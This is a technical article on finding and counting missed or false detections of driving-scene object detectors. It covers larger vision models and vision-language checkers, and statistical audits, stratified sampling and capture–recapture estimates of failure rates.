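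An unfamiliar image may not produce a warning even when the detector has missed someone. Trained networks calculate both of the vectors being compared, and the detector's vector already contains information from DINO, so the two can point in similar directions. Zimmermann and colleagues expected unfamiliar images to produce a warning by default because two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, but these vectors are not random.

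The methods that beat KGFP on handmade objects and sketches measure only how unusual the detector's features are. They barely helped on ordinary photographs, where the detector found 65.1 to 65.5 percent of people in the images they accepted, compared with 64.3 percent without any filter. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a detector can work well on unfamiliar data and fail on familiar data. Someone searching new footage could review the frames with a high predicted risk and a sample of the unusual frames with a low predicted risk.

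## Larger vision models that check detections and describe failures

A larger vision model can check a detector by searching the same footage for the same objects. The detector in a car has to process each frame in a few hundredths of a second on the car's own computer. Sathyam and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, a survey by two engineers at the driverless car company Zoox, name computing cost, limited memory and the need for real-time output as common obstacles to using large models in practice. These matter much less for recorded video, which a data centre can process overnight:

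1. Run the deployed detector on the video and store its boxes.
2. Run the larger model on the same frames. Many such models are open-vocabulary, meaning that they accept class names as text, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist".
3. Match the two sets of boxes by class and overlap.
4. Flag each unmatched box from the larger model as a suspected missed object, and each unmatched box from the detector as a suspected false detection.

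*AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that the open-vocabulary detector OWL-ViT runs at only 3 frames per second, so a minute of video at 30 frames per second would take ten minutes to process. The wording of the class names also matters, as *LexiDet-OVD* showed with "human" and "person".

### Disagreements and shared misses

Suppose a recording shows 10,000 objects and the detector misses 1,000 of them. The larger model finds 800 of those 1,000, but it also draws 1,000 boxes where there is no object and where the detector has no box. That makes 1,800 flags for missed objects, and 800 / 1,800 = 44 percent of them are real. The objects divide as follows:

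| | Larger model finds it | Larger model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector finds it | 8,900 | 100 |
| Detector misses it | 800 | 200 |

The larger model finds 9,700 of the 10,000 objects, a recall of 97 percent. If the two models' misses were unrelated, it would find about 970 of the 1,000 objects that the detector missed. It finds only 800, because small, dark or half-hidden objects are hard for both models. A good benchmark score for the larger model can therefore overstate the share of the detector's misses that it flags, which is 80 percent here.

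The 200 objects in the last cell produce no flags, like the objects that both the camera and lidar detectors missed on nuScenes. A false detection that both models make produces no flag either. The 100 objects that only the detector finds are flagged as suspected false detections, even though the detector was right.

A second check can improve precision but lower recall somewhat. If it removes 90 percent of the invented boxes and 10 percent of the real misses, 720 real misses and 100 invented boxes remain. Precision rises to 88 percent and recall falls to 72 percent.

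Shared misses are likely to be more common if the detector learned from the larger model. Sathyam and Li describe knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a large "teacher". For a teacher that gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$ and a student that gives it $q_i$, training minimises

$$L=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero when the probabilities are identical, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher gives a half-hidden cyclist a low probability, a student that matches it perfectly does too. The teacher is therefore a poor checker, because the more closely the student matches it, the fewer of the student's mistakes a comparison can reveal.

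### AIDE, from a missing category to a retrained detector

AIDE (short for Automatic Data Engine) looks for whole categories that a driving detector can't recognise, then trains the detector to find them. It has four stages:

1. **Issue Finder.** A captioning model describes an image in words. If the description names a kind of object that the detector doesn't cover, AIDE treats it as a missing category.
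2. **Data Feeder.** BLIP-2, a model that compares images with text, searches a pool of unlabelled images for the category. For motorcyclists it selected 550 images.
3. **Model Updater.** OWL-v2, the successor to OWL-ViT, draws boxes around the new objects. CLIP then classifies the contents of each box, and AIDE discards boxes that don't fit the category. The detector retrains on the remaining boxes, together with its own confident boxes for the categories it already knows, so that it doesn't forget them.
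4. **Verification.** ChatGPT writes descriptions of varied scenes that contain the new object, and BLIP-2 finds images that match. A person checks the detector's boxes on these images and can correct them, which starts another round of training.

Liang and colleagues tested this by withholding the labels of one category at a time, so the original detector had never learned the category. Each correct box from OWL-v2 therefore marks an object that the detector could not have identified, and the precision of these boxes is close to a precision of flags. The supplement to *AIDE* gives it at each stage, counting a box as correct if it overlaps a labelled object by more than 0.5:

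| Category | All OWL-v2 boxes | In images chosen by BLIP-2 | After the CLIP check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 68.3% | 76.9% | 92.9% |
| Motorcyclist | 11.1% | 19.3% | 47.2% |
| Trailer | 10.9% | 12.1% | 38.2% |
| Bicyclist | 5.3% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Construction vehicle | 11.3% | 12.8% | 16.5% |
| Average | 21.4% | 25.7% | 45.7% |

Checking individual boxes helped much more than choosing relevant images. But the final average depends heavily on traffic cones, which have a distinctive shape and colour. Without cones, the average is 34 percent, so about two of every three boxes in the other categories were wrong. Some of those boxes may be loose fits around real objects, which would still be useful flags. The table doesn't report recall, so it doesn't show how many real objects the two filters discarded.

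The CLIP check works better when the crop includes some of the area around the box. When CLIP received only the contents of each box, the retrained detector reached an average precision of 9.9 on the new categories. Enlarging the crop by a factor of 1.75 raised this to 12.0. The score for motorcyclists rose from 3.6 to 8.4, probably because the larger crop includes more of the motorcycle.

The retrained detector, a Faster R-CNN, did better on average than OWL-v2, which scored 9.7. Adding 147,000 unlabelled images from two other driving datasets to the pool raised the score to 19.8, compared with 24.1 for a detector trained on human labels. The score for construction vehicles rose from 5.7 to 19.7, although only about one in six boxes in the original pool was correct. As with Jin and colleagues' mined faces, a gain from retraining is weak evidence that the flags are precise.

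Having a person verify just ten images from the ChatGPT scenes raised the score from 12.0 to 14.2. Verifying ten images with randomly chosen boxes gave 12.7, and choosing the boxes with the most uncertain class gave 13.1. According to the supplement, the captioning model may name categories that are not in the image, and any safety-critical system should have some human oversight.

AIDE mainly saves search time. Liang and colleagues estimate that a person has to look through 874 images to find 50 that contain a given new category, which costs $43.70 before drawing any boxes. AIDE's whole process cost $2.40 with the enlarged pool.

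In *Loop Mining Large-Scale Unlabeled Data for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao et al. (2024) also start from unlabelled road images. They train one model to detect a fixed list of classes and another to find unfamiliar objects, then improve both in a loop that filters out false detections. Their method achieved the best published result at the time on CODA, a dataset of unusual road obstacles.

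### Mining a million hours of video with SAM 3

SAM 3, a model from Meta, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", outlines every matching object in an image or video, and tracks each one. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) produced the model's training data with a data engine, a loop in which the current model proposes labels, people and other models check them, and the corrected labels train the next version.

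For video, the engine searched a pool on the order of a million hours for clips of 5 to 30 seconds that would be hard to track:

1. Filters removed static footage and clips with a cut between camera shots.
2. Text queries such as "group of dogs" retrieved clips of many kinds of subject, with a preference for groups and crowds.
3. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images or video in words, answered a set of questions about whether each clip contained various difficult situations. Clips with more "yes" answers had priority.
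4. A similarity search found more clips like the ones that human annotators had already identified as difficult.

SAM 3 then outlined the objects in each clip. To remove easy cases, the engine dropped every phrase with fewer than three matching objects, then every video with fewer than two remaining phrases. A single pedestrian on an empty road would therefore never reach an annotator. Because the count comes from SAM 3's output, the rule could also discard a crowd that SAM 3 had failed to find.

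The final training set has 52,500 clips averaging 14 seconds each, or about 204 hours in total. That is roughly one hour for every 5,000 in the pool.

People verified all of it. One annotator checked that each clip was usable and that its objects were hard to track but still identifiable. Another removed wrong outlines, corrected poor ones and added missing objects, and a final check looked for anything still missing. This is slow work. In one test, annotators who started from SAM 3's proposals took 54 minutes for each phrase in a clip, while those who started from the phrase alone took 38. The annotators with proposals also outlined 9 percent more objects, probably because the proposals drew their attention to objects they would otherwise have missed.

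Still images needed less human work. Carion and colleagues trained two versions of the language model Llama 3.2 on earlier human decisions. One judges whether an outline is good, and the other whether any matching object was missed. People then focused on the images that failed these checks, which roughly doubled the speed of labelling. On missing objects, the model agreed with the majority of annotators 81.1 percent of the time, while a single human annotator did so 81.8 percent of the time. The model is about as reliable as a person on this task, but both disagreed with the majority in nearly one case in five.

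Carion and colleagues used the engine to find SAM 3's own failures. To find another detector's failures, one could give SAM 3 the detector's class names and compare its boxes with the detector's. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, so searching a minute of video for one class would take just under a minute if each frame were treated as a separate image.

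For this use, SAM 3 must not find objects merely because the prompt names them. Its training includes "hard negatives", phrases for objects that an earlier version wrongly found in an image. In a test of whether the named object was present, training with 30 such phrases per image raised the correlation between SAM 3's answers and the correct ones from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. SAM 3 still performs poorly on specialised categories such as aircraft types and on unusual images such as thermal video. A company that runs detectors on thermal cameras would need to retrain it before relying on its disagreements with those detectors.

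### Checkers that invent and overlook objects

Vision-language models seem well suited to checking flags, because a user can ask them whether a box contains a pedestrian. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) measured how often three such models make mistakes about what an image contains in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*. They asked each model to list the vehicles, people and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes, and compared the lists with new human annotations.

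| Model | Lists without an error | Invented objects | Overlooked objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 |

All three overlooked far more objects than they invented. This is the worse kind of error when searching for missed objects, because a reviewer can dismiss an invented object in a few seconds, but an object that both the detector and the vision model overlook stays hidden. The counts are somewhat harsh, because the instructions excluded people on the pavement, so a real pedestrian listed there counted as an invented object. The models are also old, and newer ones may do considerably better.

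Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tested whether one model can check another. LLaVA listed the objects in each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four lists supported the first. GPT-4o accepted only 62 of the 1,000 lists, and 57 of those were correct. It rejected the other 938, of which 305 contained an error. That is 33 percent, hardly more than the 31 percent of all lists that contained one, so a rejection was almost worthless as a flag. (The study must define an error more loosely here, because it counts 690 of LLaVA's lists as correct, while only 78 matched the annotations exactly.)

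Newer models often report that a missing part of an object is visible. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) removed one expected part of an object, such as an aeroplane's engines, from each of 118 photographs and asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models reported the part as visible in 93 to 98 percent of the original photographs, but correctly answered "not visible" for only 44.1 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75.4 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of the edited ones.

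These rates give a rough idea of how such a checker might affect the 1,800 flags in the earlier example. If a model confirmed real objects as often as it recognised the original parts, and confirmed invented objects as often as it reported the removed parts, the precision of the flags would rise from 44 percent to between 58 and 76 percent, depending on the model. The real figure could well be higher, because Guo and colleagues chose cases in which the rest of the object strongly suggests the missing part. They present the test as evidence that the problem exists, not as a measure of how common it is. The closest case in traffic might be a parked bicycle that leads a model to report a cyclist.

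Extra evidence gave the models limited help. Guo and colleagues provided a simulated object detector result that correctly showed no detection of the part. When the models received it before answering, their accuracy was between 57.6 and 72.9 percent, so none beat the best result without it. When they received it after a first answer and then answered again, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 82.2 percent, but most of the others stayed below 75. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer did not improve its results, and tools for cropping or brightening the image made little difference for the three models tested with them.

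Open-vocabulary detectors failed in a different way on the same photographs. At its usual threshold, OWLv2 reported few of the removed parts, but it also missed some parts that were present. At a lower threshold it confused similar things, and in one case mistook the spout hole of a drinking fountain for the drain. YOLOE, a faster model, found only about 70 percent of the original parts even at a threshold of 0.01. Using a detector to propose boxes and a language model to judge them might therefore work better than using either alone. However, the test with simulated detector results suggests that the language model's judgement shouldn't be final.

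### Grouping failures and describing them

Even when the flags are precise, a reviewer may have thousands of separate images to look through. Grouping similar failures makes it easier to see what they have in common. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that forms these groups and describes each one in words.

VISLIX first calculates an embedding for each object together with its surroundings, so a pedestrian in front of a shop and one in a field get different embeddings. It compresses each embedding to ten numbers and groups the objects that lie close together. For each failure, GPT-3.5 then sends questions about the image to the vision-language model LLaVA. The first questions cover the weather, the lighting and anything that blocks the object, and GPT-3.5 can add up to ten more. It uses the answers to write a short explanation of the failure. VISLIX then removes the explanations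 in each group that differ most from the rest, and GPT-3.5 summarises those that remain.

In one group, a car detector had put boxes on buses. According to the summary, the likely causes were that buses and cars have similar shapes, sizes and colours, and that some buses were partly hidden. The filter made the summary more specific, since one based on randomly chosen explanations contained only the vaguer phrase "large vehicles, such as trucks or buses".

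Experts who examined the groups agreed with 65 percent of the descriptions, were neutral about 21 percent and disagreed with 14 percent. Their ratings measure whether a description fits the images in a group, but can't establish that the described feature caused the failures, since the detector may perform the same on images without it. For example, the pedestrians in a group described as "people in rain" could have been missed because they were far away.

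Yan and colleagues also used the descriptions to choose training images for a person detector. They selected eight groups, retrieved training images that matched them and trained the detector for one more round:

| Extra training | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 0.799 | 0.754 |
| On the original training images | 0.607 | 0.778 | 0.727 |
| On images with similar embeddings | 0.630 | 0.833 | 0.788 |
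| On images that match the descriptions | 0.655 | 0.827 | 0.785 |

The descriptions worked about as well as the embeddings, so they retained most of the information needed to find relevant images. But each setting has only one result. The scores for the eight groups also come from the same groups that produced the descriptions, so they don't show whether a description can predict failures on new data. To test that, one would collect new images that match a description, label them, and compare the detector's failure rate on them with its rate on similar images that don't match.

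VISLIX needs labelled errors from the start. Its prompts to GPT-3.5 include whether a failure is a missed object or a false detection, and a description of the labelled object where there is one. SAM 3's engine also depends on human judgments. Its checking models were trained on an initial set of 4.3 million human-verified image–phrase pairs, and its similarity search starts from clips that people found difficult. AIDE can start without a labelled example of the new category.

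On unlabelled video, disagreements between the detector and a larger model could replace the labelled errors that VISLIX uses, but the larger model's mistakes would then form groups too. If the larger model draws boxes around mannequins in shop windows, the boxed images will have similar embeddings, and VISLIX may describe them convincingly as pedestrians that the detector misses behind glass. The reviewer should therefore check a sample of images from each group before reading its description.

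## What mined failures measure and what a labelled test set measures

A company can find, group and describe thousands of its detector's failures and still not know how often the detector fails. Suppose people label 1,000 random frames of street video and find failures in 20 of them. Then the detector probably fails on about 2 percent of all frames in that video. If a mining method flags 1,000 frames and 850 contain real failures, the flags have a precision of 85 percent, but the detector might fail on 0.1 percent of all frames or on 10 percent.

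Software engineers make the same distinction. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) separate testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. To estimate reliability, testers draw inputs from the operational profile, the distribution of situations that will occur in use. Testers looking for faults usually ignore this profile and try inputs that seem likely to make the system fail.

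The number of faults a mining method finds is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Removing a thousand such faults lowers the failure rate only as much as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Targeted tests can even be worse than random ones at finding faults. In a simplified case, a system has one fault, which a random test triggers with probability $q$ and a targeted test with probability $d$. Engineers fix the fault if any of $t$ tests triggers it. The expected failure rate afterwards is

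$$q(1-q)^t\ \text{with random tests},\qquad q(1-d)^t\ \text{with targeted tests}$$

so targeted tests are better only if $d>q$. With $q=0.001$, a thousand random tests overlook the fault 37 percent of the time. A thousand targeted tests overlook it less than 1 percent of the time if $d=0.005$, but 82 percent of the time if $d=0.0002$. A search for flicker is an extreme example of a poor target if the fault makes the detector miss a pedestrian in every frame, because then $d$ is zero.

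### Rare kinds of failure

In his 2018 NASA talk, Koopman used simple arithmetic to show why finding and fixing failures may hardly change their rate. He imagined two driverless cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, and the other can meet 100,000 kinds, each much rarer. Each car drives a billion test miles, and engineers fix every problem they see.

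| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

The test estimates the original failure rate equally well for both cars, since each meets about 1,000 surprises. But the fixes could make the car with 100 kinds of surprise safe and leave the car with 100,000 kinds almost as dangerous as before. Engineers can tell roughly which case they are in by counting repeats. Late in the test, nearly every surprise resembles an earlier one if there are 100 kinds, while nearly every surprise is new if there are 100,000.

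Mining lets a company search many more miles than people could label, but even if it caught every surprise in ten billion miles, it would reveal only about 10 percent of the 100,000 kinds. Koopman also wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that such a heavy-tailed distribution could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing unworkable.

The arithmetic assumes that every fix works. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems which learn the whole driving task at once are harder to correct, but says the cause isn't yet clear.

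### An audit of a million frames

A company that already has flags can estimate the failure rate with a fairly small number of random labels. Suppose a mining method searches 1,000,000 frames, about nine hours of video at 30 frames per second, and flags 10,000 of them. The audit then has four steps:

1. Draw 400 of the flagged frames at random and check them. If 340 contain a real failure, the precision is 85 percent, so the method has found about 10,000 × 0.85 = 8,500 failing frames.
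2. Draw 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged frames at random and search each one for failures. If 12 contain one, the method has overlooked about 990,000 × 0.012 = 11,880 failing frames.
3. Add the two estimates. The detector fails on about 20,380 frames, or 2.04 percent.
4. Divide the failures found by the total. The recall of the flags is 8,500 / 20,380 = 42 percent.

With $N$ frames, $F$ flags, a failure share of $\hat p$ among the checked flags and $\hat u$ among the checked unflagged frames, the general estimates are

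$$\text{failures}=F\hat p+(N-F)\hat u,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{F\hat p}{F\hat p+(N-F)\hat u}$$

The main uncertainty comes from the count of 12 failures in 1,000 frames, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of about 0.62 to 2.09 percent. The method could have overlooked between about 6,200 and 20,700 failing frames, which puts its recall between 29 and 58 percent. This range is wide, but it is enough to reject any claim that the method reliably finds most failures. The failure rate itself lies between about 1.5 and 2.9 percent. People had to look at only 1,400 frames, or 0.14 percent of the video.

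Epidemiologists use an estimator of the same form to count cases of a disease. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) combines the cases that a surveillance system has found with those in a random sample of the population:

$$\hat N=n_{11}+n_{10}+\frac{n_{01}}{\psi}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of cases found in both sources, $n_{10}$ the number found only in the surveillance system, $n_{01}$ the number found only in the random sample, and $\psi$ the sampling fraction. In the audit, $n_{01}$ is 12 and $\psi$ is 1,000 / 990,000, so each of the 12 failures represents 990 frames.

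Even if people found no failures in the 1,000 unflagged frames, up to 0.3 percent of all unflagged frames, or almost 3,000, could still contain failures at 95 percent confidence. To show that the flags have a recall of at least 99 percent, people would have to check about 35,000 unflagged frames without finding a failure.

Annotators' mistakes also matter more here than when they check the flags. If an annotator wrongly reports a failure in 0.5 percent of the good frames, the count rises from 12 to about 17 and the estimated recall falls from 42 to 34 percent. A second person can recheck the 17 reported failures in a few minutes. Overlooked failures are harder to correct, because someone would have to search all 1,000 frames again.

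The frames must also come from across the whole recording. A thousand consecutive frames cover only 33 seconds, which the car might spend at one red light. Even a random sample describes only these nine hours. To estimate the failure rate for a year of driving, the company would have to sample from many days and routes.

### Choosing which frames to label

Flags can make the estimate of the failure rate more precise, though not by much if their recall is low. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes how to divide a labelling budget between groups of images. Neyman allocation, the split that makes the estimate most precise, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the results within it.

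For the audit, Neyman allocation would assign about 45 of the 1,400 checks to flagged frames and the rest to unflagged ones. The estimated failure rate would then have the same standard error as an estimate from about 2,250 purely random frames, or 1.6 times as many. If the flags had 90 percent recall and the same precision, matching the estimate would take about seven times as many random frames. The extra checks on flagged frames in the original audit are still useful for measuring the flags' precision and collecting examples.

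Fogliato and colleagues found similar variation when they estimated the accuracy of an image classifier. Grouping images by predicted performance reduced the number of labels needed about tenfold on one dataset and fivefold on another, but not at all on a third. The reduction depended on how well they could predict which images the classifier would get wrong.

The difference estimator uses predictions of detector failure without dividing the images into groups. It averages the predictions over all images, then corrects this average with a labelled random sample. Suppose a failure predictor gives an average risk of 3.0 percent over a million frames of video. On a random sample of 1,000 frames, the predictor's average is 3.1 percent, but the detector fails on only 2.0 percent. The predictor was 1.1 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole video is 1.9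 percent. Estimates of mAP without labels, such as those based on box stability, have no such correction for new footage.

A company can also give each frame its own chance of selection and favour the ones that look risky. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that choosing the images on which a model is least certain will probably make it look worse than it is, because those images tend to be harder than average. To remove this bias, they weight the result on the $m$-th chosen image by

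$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $M$ the number to be labelled and $q_m$ the probability of choosing that image at that step. If all remaining images have the same chance, every weight is 1. If an image had ten times the usual chance and the budget is a small part of the total, its weight is about 0.1. The average of the weighted results is then an unbiased estimate.

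Weighting can't correct for frames that had no chance of being selected, so a set of only flagged frames, however large, can't give a failure rate for the whole video. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the certification company DNV, recommends taking some test cases from risky situations and some from ordinary operation. The ordinary cases also protect the estimate if the prediction of which situations are risky is poor.

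### Estimating overlooked failures from the overlap between cues

One could try to estimate the total number of failures without labelling a random sample, by comparing the failures that two mining methods find. Ecologists use a similar method, capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them and later catch a second group. If a third of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about a third of the population.

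For the detector RRC on KITTI, Ramanagopal and colleagues report 1,335 suspected misses from the tracker and 1,509 from the stereo cameras, with 493 in common. If we treat these as two catches, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{1335\times1509}{493}\approx4{,}090$$

The two cues together flagged 2,351 different errors, so about 1,740 would remain unflagged. Ramanagopal and colleagues did not make this calculation. It is only an illustration and is probably wrong, because detector failures violate the method's assumptions.

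*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions of capture-recapture estimation. The population must not change between the two catches, and researchers must be able to recognise every animal they catch twice. The catches must be independent, and every animal must have the same chance of capture.

Wrong flags distort the estimate because they are counted as detector errors when they aren't. If 10 percent of each cue's flags are wrong and none of these fall in the overlap, the real counts are about 1,202 and 1,358, still with 493 in common, and the estimate drops from 4,090 to about 3,310. Loose boxes that make one car count as two errors also inflate the estimate.

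Dependence between the cues probably causes a larger error in the other direction. Both cues are likely to find large, nearby cars that the detector loses briefly, and both are likely to overlook small or half-hidden ones. Suppose there are two groups of misses:

| | Easy misses | Hard misses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,200 | 7,000 | 8,200 |
| Chance that each cue finds one | 60% | 10% | |
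| Found by the tracker | 720 | 700 | 1,420 |
| Found by the stereo cameras | 720 | 700 | 1,420 |
| Found by both | 432 | 70 | 502 |

These totals are close to the real counts, and they give an estimate of 1,420 × 1,420 / 502, or about 4,020. The true number is 8,200, more than twice the estimate, and this error cannot be detected from the three totals alone.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare disease registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that positive dependence between two sources causes an underestimate and negative dependence an overestimate. It recommends at least three sources, because measuring the dependence between two sources requires a third. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, neither independence nor an equal chance of capture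 can be tested directly.

A third cue, such as lidar, might help with the dependence between tracking and stereo, but it won't help with consistent failures if it also relies on the camera detector finding the car at some point. Adding 5,000 misses of cars that the detector never finds in either camera would leave all three totals in the example unchanged, so the estimate would still be 4,020.

A random sample avoids these difficulties. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains that the independence condition holds by design if one source is a simple random sample drawn without regard to the other. The audit above uses the same principle. People who label random frames can find a car that the detector consistently misses as easily as one it detects on and off, as long as they can see it.

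### Failure rates by condition

Companies often want to know whether a detector does worse at night, in rain or at a particular junction. As with the Oxford maps, they can't tell this from flags per frame and need the number of failures per object present. Suppose a company mines 100,000 frames by day and 100,000 at night for missed pedestrians, then labels random frames from both to estimate the other rows below. A pedestrian visible in ten frames counts ten times.

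| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Real misses among them | 2,700 | 1,200 |
| Misses without a flag | 12,300 | 10,800 |
| All misses | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| Pedestrians present | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Misses per pedestrian present | 5% | 20% |

The method flags half as many misses per frame at night as during the day, although the detector is four times as likely to miss a pedestrian at night. Fewer pedestrians are out then, so even the true number of misses per frame is lower. Correcting the count for wrong flags and overlooked misses would therefore not reveal the higher miss rate.

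Counting the detector's own boxes isn't enough to find the number of pedestrians present, because the boxes omit the pedestrians it missed. *DISCount* (2023) offers a way to estimate such totals with fewer labels. It uses a detector to choose which images from a large collection people should check, and aims for unbiased object counts even when the detector is unreliable.

Separate rates also make it possible to predict the overall rate in a different place. With rates $\theta_i$ and conditions that make up shares $w_i$ of the pedestrians a vehicle meets, the overall rate is

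$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\theta_i$$

Zhao and colleagues use a sum of this form for driving scenarios. If a detector misses 5 percent of pedestrians by day and 20 percent at night, a vehicle that meets 10 percent of its pedestrians at night misses 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 percent overall. A vehicle that meets half of its pedestrians at night misses 12.5 percent. A test score from the first vehicle would therefore poorly predict the second vehicle's miss rate, even though both use the same detector.

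Rare conditions may hardly appear in a random sample of the whole video, so it is better to draw a separate sample from each condition. About 100 labelled pedestrians by day and 100 at night are enough to distinguish miss rates of 5 and 20 percent. Reliably distinguishing 5 from 6 percent takes about 8,000 in each condition. The pedestrians must be different people in different scenes, because labelling the same person in 100 consecutive frames adds little information.

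### Errors in the labels

A failure rate estimated from a labelled test set is only as good as the labels' description of the scene. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, annotators relabelled four standard datasets. They marked every possible object and drew a box around each, and at least 11 people judged what each object was. Experts then looked for objects that were still missing, checking the whole validation set for Cityscapes and random images for the other three datasets.

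| Dataset | Change in number of labelled objects | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Some of the objects missing from the original labels are not labelling mistakes. KITTI's original labels mark some regions to ignore, and the experts counted objects there too. COCO sometimes has one box for a whole group, which may partly explain why its number of objects rose much more than the share of missing objects would suggest. Most of the missing objects were also small or unclear. Missing objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and that annotators could identify with high agreement amounted to only 2.4 percent of KITTI's original total and 7.3 percent of COCO's.

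The new labels changed the detectors' scores considerably, even though this comparison used only the labels with high agreement:

| Detector | COCO mAP, original labels | COCO mAP, new labels | KITTI mAP, original labels | KITTI mAP, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

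*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* concludes that the ranking of detectors remains largely stable. That fairly describes COCO, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, moves from last to first among the four detectors in this table. Some of its boxes that counted as false detections under the original labels probably matched real cars. The other three detectors had apparently learned to leave out the same objects as KITTI's annotators.

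Missing labels can hide a detector's failures. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and annotators overlook 100 of them, mostly small or dark. The detector misses 50 of the 900 labelled pedestrians and 60 of the 100 unlabelled ones. The miss rate measured on the test set is 5.6 percent, but the true rate is 11 percent. The 40 unlabelled pedestrians that the detector finds are counted as false detections.

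Mining can help repair the labels. The study compared several ways of finding label errors, and the best was to take the detector's boxes that match no label and review the most confident first. At its best setting, this method had 57 percent precision and 62 percent recall on KITTI, and 38 percent precision and 51 percent recall on COCO. Three methods designed for the task did worse on all four datasets. But none of these methods can find a pedestrian whom both the annotators and the detector missed.

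### Adding mined failures to a test set

Adding labelled mined failures to a random test set makes the set harder, but the failure rate measured on it then overstates how often the detector will fail in use. Suppose the random set has 10,000 frames and the detector from the audit fails on 204 of them, or 2.04 percent. Adding 850 confirmed failures raises this to 1,054 of 10,850 frames, or 9.7 percent, even though the detector and the video it will process in use are unchanged.

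The enlarged set is also biased against the detector whose failures were added to it. Suppose a new detector also fails on 2.04 percent of all frames but shares only half of the old one's failures. It would fail on 204 of the random frames and about 425 of the added ones, which is 5.8 percent of the enlarged set. The company would conclude that the new detector fails 40 percent less often, although both fail on the same share of all frames.

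Weights can solve this if the company keeps a random sample of all flagged frames, including those where the flag was wrong, because the new detector may fail on some frames that the old one got right. In the audit, flagged frames make up 1 percent of the video and unflagged frames 99 percent. If the new detector fails on 180 of the 400 flagged frames and 16 of the 1,000 unflagged ones, its failure rate is 0.01 × 45 + 0.99 × 1.6 = 2.03 percent. That is about the same as the old detector's rate, even though the new one fails on far fewer of the flagged frames. This comparison requires complete labels for all 1,400 frames, because knowing where the old detector failed isn't enough to tell where the new one fails.

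It is simpler to keep the mined failures as a separate test. Engineers can run each new version of the detector on them to see whether it still misses the worker in the neon vest, and use the random set to estimate the overall failure rate. The separate test is especially useful if retraining doesn't always fix a known failure, as Koopman suggests. The test frames must come from different clips than the new training images. Otherwise the detector may pass because it was trained on a frame of the same worker from a fraction of a second earlier.
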